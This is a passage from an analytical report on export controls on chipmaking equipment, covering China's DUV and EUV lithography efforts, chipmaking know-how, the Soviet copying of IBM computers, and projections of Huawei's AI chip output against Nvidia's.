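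Leadership in lithography has therefore changed hands, but the changes were decades apart. The companies that gained ground could also buy the best components and test their machines with leading chipmakers. ASML bought lenses from Zeiss and developed EUV so closely with TSMC that a TSMC director called them "one team".

### Machines that outlast the chips they make

ASML said in the early 2020s that about 95% of the lithography systems it had sold over the previous 30 years were still in use. ASML has an interest in saying its machines last, but the second-hand market supports the claim. Reuters found older ASML machines for sale at Chinese auctions in October 2025.

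If lithography machines last 25 years on average, owners retire about 4% of them each year. After five years, 82% would still be running, compared with about a third of AI chips if 20% are retired each year. ASML's designs also last, and its main DUV line is still based on the immersion platform it introduced in about 2008.

Many layers of a modern chip don't need EUV, so a factory can print those with its old DUV machines and buy EUV machines for the rest. TSMC's old lithography machines therefore don't hold it back the way old furnaces held back American steelmakers.

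Short chip lifetimes actually make lithography capacity more important, because a country that retires its chips faster needs more machines to make the replacements.

Long machine lifetimes also help China. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to Low and colleagues. At a 4% retirement rate, it would lose about seven of these a year, though fewer at first because they are new. Many could still be working in the 2040s. A stockpile of AI chips would be nearly worthless by then, so buying machines before a ban works much better than buying chips. The machines let China keep producing at its present level, but it needs more of them to expand much further.

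### How governments restricted the machines

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. In 2019 the Dutch government withheld the licence for a machine that the Chinese contract chipmaker SMIC had ordered.

After the October 2022 rules restricted what American engineers could do for Chinese plants, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Japan started requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. That September the Dutch government began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, and a year later it added two older models that the United States had already restricted for some Chinese plants.

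These rules left a substantial gap, because some Chinese plants can still buy the NXT:1980Di under licence. This immersion machine from 2015 can make 7-nanometre chips with multipatterning. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024, 33% in 2025 and about 20% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close most of this gap. It would ban sales of immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Hua Hong, another contract chipmaker. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules.

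The bill would also ban servicing of the machines these companies already own, which could matter more than the ban on sales. Lithography machines need spare parts, software and frequent adjustment. If losing ASML's support raised the retirement rate from 4% to 15% a year, 44% of China's machines would still work after five years, instead of 82%. Nobody knows what the effect would be, because Chinese factories have been preparing and already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

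The MATCH Act's prospects were uncertain in early December 2026. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and needed changes, which could delay it until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, December 8, 2026). The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to argue against it. His government wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies export, and the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026).

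A tighter ban could also speed up China's efforts to build its own machines, by giving its factories still more reason to try them. This is a serious objection, but China makes so few immersion machines that for several years a ban would probably take away more capacity than domestic suppliers could replace.

### What SMIC can do with DUV

SMIC makes Huawei's advanced chips by multipatterning on ASML's DUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips, fits about 224 million.

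Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by about 20%. TSMC plans to start production at 1.6 nanometres by 2028 and at 1.4 nanometres in 2029, so its advantage should stay roughly twofold. SMIC could push DUV further, but each step adds exposures, which raises costs and slows production.

SMIC also makes a larger share of defective chips than TSMC. In July 2025, Epoch AI cited reports that SMIC's yield on 7-nanometre chips was below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC, though SMIC may have improved since. American Affairs attributes SMIC's low and inconsistent yields to pushing ASML's machines beyond what they were designed to do.

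SMIC doesn't publish its cost per chip, but it can be roughly compared with TSMC's. With half the density, SMIC needs twice the silicon area for the same number of transistors. If its yield is 50% and TSMC's is 90%, it also needs 1.8 times the area per working chip. It would therefore need about 3.6 times as many wafers for the same number of working transistors, and each wafer takes more exposures. The yield figures come from an older process, so the real ratio could be quite different.

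Multipatterning has still worked better than many people expected in 2022. It gives China usable AI chips at a cost that the state and customers with few alternatives will accept. But SMIC needs several times as much machine time as TSMC to produce the same computing power, and the controls make these machines scarce.

### China's own DUV machines

Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies now supply 35% of the equipment that China's chip factories buy but only 18% of the lithography equipment, and that most of the lithography equipment they supply is for older chips and packaging. The most advanced Chinese lithography machine comes from Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that absorbed engineers from the older lithography firm SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei.

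Aishengna delivered its first five immersion machines for testing in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). It plans to make about 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers around 130 in a typical year. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's design to an ASML machine from 2008. The design can in principle make 7-nanometre chips by multipatterning, but nobody has published its speed or how accurately it aligns layers. One current ASML model handles 330 wafers an hour and aligns layers to within 2.5 nanometres.

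The Chinese machine also depends on foreign parts. Many important components come from Japan, and late deliveries have limited production. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the machine uses Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, China can assemble an immersion machine but can't yet make its hardest component, and tighter controls could still interrupt production.

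Huawei is funding suppliers and persuading factories to try their machines. This may matter more than any single prototype, because equipment makers need data from real production to find and fix faults. SMEE announced a 28-nanometre machine in 2023 but never put one into a factory.

### China's EUV prototype

A government laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025, and Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes involved. According to Reuters, former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, using parts from old ASML equipment and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

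By August 2026 the machine had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers had struggled most with the optics, because they couldn't get mirrors like those from Zeiss.

The light source is also too weak. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines reach about 600. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. It produced 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). If a 600-watt machine prints 200 wafers an hour and power is the only limit, a 15-watt machine would print five.

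In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Huawei's Richard Yu has made a more modest claim, telling reporters in September 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV (IT之家, *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发*, 2026).

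A few working chips would not mean that China could make them in quantity. ASML's demonstration machines appeared in 2006, 13 years before commercial production. Low and colleagues used this history to forecast when Chinese machines might enter large-scale use. For example, TSMC's 5-nanometre chips came 12 to 14 years after ASML's demonstration machines. If China's 2025 prototype is at a similar stage and progress takes as long, China would reach 5-nanometre chips between 2037 and 2039.

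| Basis of the forecast | Chinese DUV machines making 7 nm chips | Chinese EUV machines making 5 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time the whole industry took | 2032 to 2038 | 2038 to 2044 |
| Time ASML took from a comparable machine | 2033 to 2036 | 2037 to 2039 |

The method relies almost entirely on the experience of one company, ASML, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. China knows which approach works, so it can skip mistakes such as ASML's early attempt to make the light with xenon instead of tin. It can hire ASML's former staff, steal designs and take apart machines it already owns. It also has generous state funding, and AI may speed up the software and simulation work.

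On the other hand, ASML's suppliers were already among the best in the world, while many of China's came out of university laboratories. Even for DUV, Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist used, and they have barely begun research on photoresist for EUV. Copying EUV should still be faster than inventing it was, so large-scale Chinese EUV production in the early 2030s is possible, but it would require unusually quick progress on several difficult parts at once.

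### Stacking transistors instead of shrinking them

Huawei is also trying to increase transistor density without better lithography. Its LogicFolding technique splits a processor's circuits between two pieces of silicon and bonds the pieces face to face. A square millimetre of chip then holds two layers of transistors, and some signals take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one.

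Huawei first used LogicFolding in a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre than in the previous chip, 41% lower power consumption and a 13% higher peak clock speed. The first Ascend AI chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030, and Huawei aims to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031.

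AI chips are much harder to fold than phone chips, partly because they are larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. If faults are equally common everywhere, the yield of a chip with area A is

yield = 0.7^(A/137)

For an 800-square-millimetre AI chip, this gives a yield of 12%. If a factory bonds whole wafers together without matching good chips to good chips, both layers have to work, so the yield falls to 49% for the phone chip and less than 2% for the AI chip, before any bonding faults. Huawei can reduce the problem by using smaller pieces, as it already does. At 400 square millimetres, about 35% of single pieces and 12% of folded pairs would work. Testing the pieces before bonding them would also help.

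Heat is another difficulty. Stacking makes the inner layer harder to cool, and an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, while a phone processor uses perhaps 10.

Huawei does have good access to bonding equipment. Austria's EV Group and the Dutch company Besi make important bonding machines that the export controls don't cover, and YMTC already bonds wafers to make flash memory. Stacks of three or more layers would be harder to make because they need vertical connections through the silicon, and the controls cover some of the machines that make these connections.

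### Do any of these open a window for China?

TSMC used multipatterning before SMIC did, so SMIC's use of it doesn't make TSMC's experience less useful. A latecomer that copies ASML's EUV machines follows ASML's path, but has to do so without the suppliers ASML relied on.

LogicFolding is more promising because it relies less on lithography and more on bonding, where China is stronger. But the leaders can stack transistors too. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will reportedly use stacked pieces from TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while two layers of SMIC's N+4 would hold about 274 million. The twofold gap therefore remains if both sides stack two layers.

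China would benefit more if the leading chipmakers soon reached a limit on stacking, or if Chinese companies learned to stack many more layers than TSMC. Neither has happened. But Huawei will gain experience from making tens of millions of phone chips before it attempts an AI chip, and its lack of EUV gives it a strong reason to keep working on stacking.

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing want to make EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres around. This could be a more fundamental change, because it would make experience with tin droplets and lasers less valuable. A machine using this light would still need mirrors, photoresist and precise wafer handling, where ASML and its suppliers would keep their lead. An American company, xLight, is also developing an accelerator source for ASML's machines, so the technology could just as easily strengthen ASML as its Chinese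 competitors.

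## Manufacturing know-how and the Soviet attempt to copy

Even if China had ASML's best machines, it would still have to learn to make good chips with them. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand manufacturing steps over several months, and a mistake in almost any step can ruin it.

### What chipmakers know

Each step has a recipe of temperatures, pressures, gases and timings. The equipment maker suggests a starting recipe, but the factory has to adjust it because the steps affect one another. A film that is slightly too thick may cause no trouble until an etching step weeks later.

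Engineers then have to work out which of the thousand steps caused a fault, and large production runs make this easier. The CIA's declassified assessment *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) noted that American chipmakers credited much of their high yield to their production volume, which quickly exposed the steps that ruined the most chips.

Engineers carry much of this knowledge in their heads. Equipment makers hold more of it, because they improve their machines with data from the factories that run them. A company that buys an old machine at auction doesn't get the knowledge of either group.

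### How a few defects ruin many chips

If defects land on a wafer at random, the share of good chips is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. Suppose one factory averages 0.1 defects per square centimetre and another averages 0.3, or one extra defect for every five square centimetres.

| Chip area | Yield at 0.1 defects | Yield at 0.3 defects | Advantage of the cleaner factory |
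|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² (a phone chip) | 90% | 74% | 1.2 times |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 30% | 2.2 times |
| 8 cm² (a large AI chip) | 45% | 9% | 5 times |

The second factory could compete in phone chips, but it would need five times as many wafers to match the first factory's output of large AI chips. Real yields are usually somewhat better than this calculation assumes, because defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest.

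Making chips smaller raises yield proportionally more in a factory with many defects. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two processor pieces of about 6.65 cm² each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 4 cm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yield, because TSMC had reportedly made many of the older pieces and Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. At 0.3 defects per cm², the change would more than double the yield, from 14% to 30%. At 0.1 defects per cm², it would raise the yield by less than a third, from 51% to 67%.

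### Whether experience carries over

If manufacturing know-how became useless with each new process node, a latecomer could start the next one on equal terms with established firms. Irwin and Klenow found that little know-how carried over between most generations of memory chips, but newer research on other chips finds that more does.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported what they had ordered from contract chipmakers and at what price. In their model, a chipmaker's experience with a process is roughly

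H = Y + 0.18B + 0.14W

where Y is the number of wafers it has made with that process, B is the number it has made with other processes, and W is the number that chipmakers in other countries have made with the same process. Costs fall by about 22% each time H doubles.

A wafer made with another process provides about a fifth as much useful experience as one made with the current process. Most of what a factory learns is therefore specific to the process, but a company that has made tens of millions of older wafers still starts the next process with a real advantage.

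Suppose a leader has made 10 million wafers with the current process and 20 million with others, while a newcomer in another country has made 1 million with the current process and 5 million with others. If they are the only producers, the leader's H is 13.7 million and the newcomer's is 3.3 million, so the newcomer's costs are about 67% higher. If the newcomer could learn nothing from the leader, its H would be 1.9 million and its costs would be about twice the leader's.

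The 0.14 is the least certain of these numbers. Latecomers, including China, charged less than the leaders when they first offered a process, and Goldberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the latecomers had learned from the leaders. Government subsidies in the first years of production could also explain the lower prices. Goldberg and colleagues can't rule this out for China, but they found similar pricing among latecomers in several other countries.

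### How know-how crosses borders

Goldberg and colleagues suggest that customers and suppliers spread much of this knowledge. A chip designer that solves a problem with TSMC may take the solution to another factory when it orders chips there, and ASML can use what it learns at TSMC to help its other customers. Engineers who change jobs also take knowledge with them, as Samsung's early hires from American companies did.

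These routes depend on people's willingness to share, so companies can close them. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this helps explain why China stayed behind despite using policies similar to those of Korea and Taiwan, which were American allies and had better access to that technology.

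TSMC's factory in Arizona shows how well a chipmaker can transfer its own know-how when it wants to. Goldberg (2024) noted that the factory was reportedly on track to meet its 2025 production targets, although sceptics had expected the project to fail because chipmaking depends so heavily on experience. TSMC could draw on its own engineers and its usual suppliers.

SMIC has far less help. American engineers can't freely work on its advanced processes, and Nvidia doesn't order chips from it. It does have Huawei, which was a major TSMC customer until 2020 and so probably brought some of what it learned there.

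### CUDA and CANN

AI chips also depend on software, which improves as users find its faults. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, turns a model's operations into instructions that a GPU can carry out in parallel. Much of a chip's speed in practice depends on kernels, short programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Epoch AI notes that changing only the software can make the same hardware run a model more than ten times as fast.

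Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2007, and leading AI developers have used it for demanding work for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than a decade younger. Huawei has had to send engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them convert CUDA programs, according to Epoch AI.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran into these problems in 2025. Chinese authorities had urged it to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, according to a Financial Times report based on three unnamed people. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model* lists unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of CANN among the difficulties. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went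 back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. CANN was not the only cause, because slow connections are partly a hardware problem.

Chinese developers have since made a lot of progress. In 2026 the delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without ever returning to an earlier saved version. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found the claim technically plausible in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026). However, the model performs below the leading ones, and Meituan did not disclose how efficiently it used the chips.

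They also estimate that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but does eight to ten times as much useful training work. If so, weaker software, slower communication and more frequent failures reduce the Huawei chip's relative performance by up to half.

DeepSeek is now helping to recover some of that loss. On September 30, 2026, it released Ascend versions of its programming language, TileLang, and of five sets of kernels and communication tools that it had already released for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek says the tools came close to the hardware's maximum speed in several key tests (龙, *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*). The tools build on CANN (Uko, 2026, *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools to reduce reliance*), so they add to Huawei's platform instead of competing with it.

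Huawei is also trying to attract more users. It has published CANN's code and offers a free online programming environment and university courses, according to 中国青年网's *CANN开源开放打造AI人才培养和创新黑土地* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei began renting Ascend 950 clusters to customers abroad on November 30.

The export controls probably speed up CANN's improvement, because developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to use it and report its faults. Once someone writes a fast kernel, every Ascend owner can copy it for free, whereas each factory has to achieve a low defect rate for itself. Nvidia's software advantage in China will therefore probably shrink sooner than TSMC's manufacturing advantage. Nvidia's advantage has not disappeared, since DeepSeek and its Chinese rival Moonshot still appear to save their Nvidia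 chips for their most important training runs.

### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

The Soviet Union tried for two decades to keep up in computing by copying a leader that was restricting its access to technology. By the early 1950s, it was already one of the few countries that had built working electronic computers, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*.

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. The Soviet Union decided to build its own version, though sources disagree about when. The official history dates the decision to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with five Eastern European allies. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, says a senior Soviet scientist had leaked the decision at least five years earlier. In a University of Maryland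 thesis, Cappiello describes a 1967 government resolution to import foreign computers as the point when the Soviet Union chose between making its own technology and taking it from abroad.

The Soviet plan to copy IBM's design seemed sensible because the design had already succeeded and a compatible computer could use IBM's large library of programs. The resulting machines, known as Ryad, went into production from 1972.

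### Why the circuit diagrams were not enough

Soviet designers also copied American chips. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) compared the Soviet 155 series with the 7400 series from Texas Instruments. The first published Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but the factories had trouble producing the chips, and later versions had an extra transistor to match the speed of the basic American design. American manufacturers could increase speed by adding gold to exactly the right parts of the silicon, which required finer control of the process than Soviet factories seem to have had.

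Software was harder to copy than the planners expected. IBM's lowest-level code depended on the timing of IBM's circuits, so it was nearly useless on Ryad machines. Western experts judged that adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them.

A factory that the Soviet Union bought from Japan did no better. It was in Yerevan and made plated-wire memory, which stores data on magnetically coated wires. The Japanese supplier handed it over in December 1976, the same year it stopped making this kind of memory itself. The factory could make 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

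### How far behind the Soviet Union fell

The CIA's 1985 assessment compared the dates when each country first delivered similar civilian products.

| Product | Soviet lag |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Ryad mainframes (large general-purpose computers) | 7 to 8 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

These figures understate the Soviet lag, because a first delivery could be just a few machines. After allowing for quantity, quality and cost, the CIA estimated that the mainframe lag was about four years longer.

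The lag was also growing. The CIA's 1980 study estimated that Soviet mainframes were about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s. It projected that in the late 1980s the Soviet Union would be using the equivalent of early-1970s Western machines, a lag of around 15 years. A 1983 intelligence estimate, CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind in general but up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing. All these estimates come from an adversary with incomplete information, though they agree on the direction.

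### The moving target, the controls and Soviet institutions

A country that copies finished products is always behind by at least the time it takes to copy them. If AI chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years, as Nvidia's have, a country that stays seven years behind will always have chips about one-thirtieth as fast as the leader's. Replacing its chips more often would not help, because the replacements would be seven years behind too.

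But Samsung also started behind in a technology that kept advancing, and it caught up. It sold its first 64K memory chips in 1984, and the CIA thought the Soviet Union probably had sample production of 64K chips by the early 1980s. Samsung was the largest producer in 1992, while the CIA expected Soviet factories to need until the late 1980s to begin producing the next generation, 256K chips.

Samsung could buy foreign machines and hire foreign engineers. Cocom, the Western committee on export controls, made both much harder for the Soviet Union, but much controlled technology still got through. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes a centrally directed programme that bought uncontrolled technology and used spies to get the rest. A Congressional Research Service report (1982) describes how an Eastern European intelligence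 service set up dummy companies in Western Europe, some of which obtained advanced computer and chip technology. Soviet organisations also owned a few legally exported IBM computers, which entitled them to join IBM's main user group and swap software with other customers.

The controls withheld production equipment and long-term help from suppliers more effectively than they withheld designs. The CIA believed that complete factories or detailed production know-how would have let the Soviet Union narrow particular gaps, at least temporarily. The Yerevan factory suggests the benefit could be small.

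The CIA blamed the lag mainly on how the Soviet Union organised its industry. Managers had to meet production quotas, often at the expense of quality, and gained little by taking risks on new technology. Design institutes and factories were separate, so engineers sometimes had to redesign products that the factory couldn't make. Secrecy kept teams from learning about each other's work. Customers got poor support and had little way to report faults. Officials also worried that people would use computers against the state.

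East Germany did better under the same Western controls. Its ES-1040 was somewhat faster than the nearest IBM model, ran an unmodified IBM operating system and had circuit boards close to Western quality. The comparison suggests that local skill mattered a great deal, although East Germany's easier access to West German technology may explain some of the difference.

Soviet institutions were probably the largest cause of the failure, and rapid Western progress made their slowness much more damaging. The controls also made copying harder, but nobody can say by how much, because the Soviet Union never had both open access to Western technology and an industry that could use it well.

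### How China differs

China has far better institutions for developing manufacturing know-how than the Soviet Union did. Its chip companies sell to demanding commercial customers, and Huawei and SMIC work closely together on design and manufacturing. China also produces chips in large volumes. Non-Communist companies shipped 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that the Soviet Union made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many, which gave its engineers few faults to learn from.

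Chinese factories have mastered older processes. In the survey data that Goldberg and colleagues used, every order from China between 2005 and 2008 had a yield above 75%, compared with 89% of orders from Taiwan. Taiwan's figure was lower mainly because its factories were making newer chips that were harder to produce.

China does share some of the Soviet Union's problems. Officials pressed DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips before the chips were good enough for the job. Huawei, Cambricon and several other companies also sell AI chips with incompatible software, so engineers have to solve the same problems separately for each. But these companies compete for customers, and DeepSeek was able to switch back to Nvidia when the Huawei chips failed.

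The controls on China are probably harder to evade than those on the Soviet Union were in one important respect. The Soviet Union could use a dummy company to buy computers or chip designs from many sellers, but an EUV machine has only one maker and needs that maker's engineers to keep it running.

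## China's AI chip supply under the controls

Chinese companies get AI compute by buying Chinese chips, importing foreign ones under licence, buying smuggled ones, and renting chips in other countries. Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, and in 2026 it will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. The gap between the compute available to Chinese and American companies is much smaller than the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's production, because a large part of China's supply still comes from abroad.

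### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so Epoch AI estimated the number from the memory Huawei could obtain. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, which matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 5.6 times |
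| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Compute in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 times |
| Average compute per chip in 2026 | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces at most 6% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is gaining on Nvidia in the number of chips it makes, so most of the remaining gap comes from the performance of each chip.

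The Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip, is about half as fast on 8-bit numbers as the H100, which began shipping four years earlier. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate a fivefold lead, which is probably for 8-bit speeds.

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by less in memory bandwidth than in calculation. Nvidia's B300 moves 8 terabytes a second, and the 950DT, the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with the faster memory, moves 4. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 costs about $40,000 and a 950DT about $20,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar but the same bandwidth. A Chinese company that mainly runs models for users may therefore lose less by buying Huawei's chips than the 26-fold gap suggests. These ratings leave out software, though, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real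 gap wider.

### Why memory limits Huawei's output

To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every word or part of a word. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes, a chip with 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth can read them 40 times a second, so it can generate at most 40 words or parts of words a second for a single user. A chip with 1.6 terabytes a second can generate at most 16. Bandwidth matters less when the chip is processing a user's question, because it can process many words each time it reads the parameters.

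Huawei has designed its chips around this difference. The 950PR, meant for reading questions, has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second. It probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. The 950DT, meant for writing answers, has the same processor but uses HBM, which is scarce. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 output as follows.

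| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, but that third provides more than 40% of the compute because the older 910C is rated higher in H100-equivalents than the 950.

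Most of the foreign memory comes from a stockpile. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, just before the United States restricted its sale. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for at most 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile and expects it to run out in 2026. In 2024 Huawei also obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Huawei's recent output is therefore higher than China could achieve by itself.

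Processors are a less immediate problem for Huawei than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. Some of the capacity has to go to phone processors, but Huawei would still run out of HBM first.

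CXMT is expanding HBM production quickly. Epoch AI uses industry estimates that its capacity will rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Little of the 2026 increase will reach customers that year, because CXMT is adding the capacity gradually and an AI chip is finished about five months after work on its memory begins. These two delays cut Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of AI chips with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

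### The outlook for 2028 and 2030

For its main projection, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's supply in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers take more. It also assumes that Huawei gets all of XMC's supply, which it puts at a tenth of CXMT's. It assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in both 2027 and 2028.

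The ratio of the companies' output is then the ratio of their usable HBM multiplied by the ratio of their compute per gigabyte.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Lead in compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Lead in memory bandwidth produced | 71 times | 32 times |

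By 2028, China's memory shortage will have eased a great deal, but Nvidia will be getting much more computing power from each gigabyte of memory. Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's because SMIC's manufacturing process limits Huawei's designs. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about seven times in 2026. It expects Huawei's first Ascend chip close to Nvidia's B200, from late 2024, to appear in late 2028.

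On these assumptions, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. This figure covers only chips with Chinese HBM, which amount to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026, so Huawei's share on that measure doubles in two years. Its total 2026 share is nearly 4%, but that includes chips with foreign HBM and the 950PR, which has no HBM. If the gap kept halving every two years, it would take another 13 years after 2028 to close.

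Epoch AI also tried a scenario for 2030 that is more optimistic about Chinese production, in which Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That would give them 18 times as much HBM capacity as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. If Nvidia's output grew by 30% a year after 2028, Huawei would produce 7% to 11% as much as Nvidia in 2030. Epoch AI calls this a rough scenario, and it had to guess the speed and memory of a chip that Huawei hasn't yet described.

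Smuggling more memory wouldn't close the gap either. Even if Huawei spent over $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

The projection for Nvidia is also uncertain, because reports of how much memory its 2028 chip will have range from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If each chip has more memory, Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same memory supply. But even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei could from Chinese HBM.

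An earlier forecast by the Council on Foreign Relations similarly put Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two forecasts probably share some inputs, such as the companies' published plans.

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also increasing production of their own AI chips. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its sales data but estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production. At that share, all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5% of Nvidia's output. These companies compete with Huawei for the same memory, so part of their growth reduces Huawei's production.

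### Licensed imports

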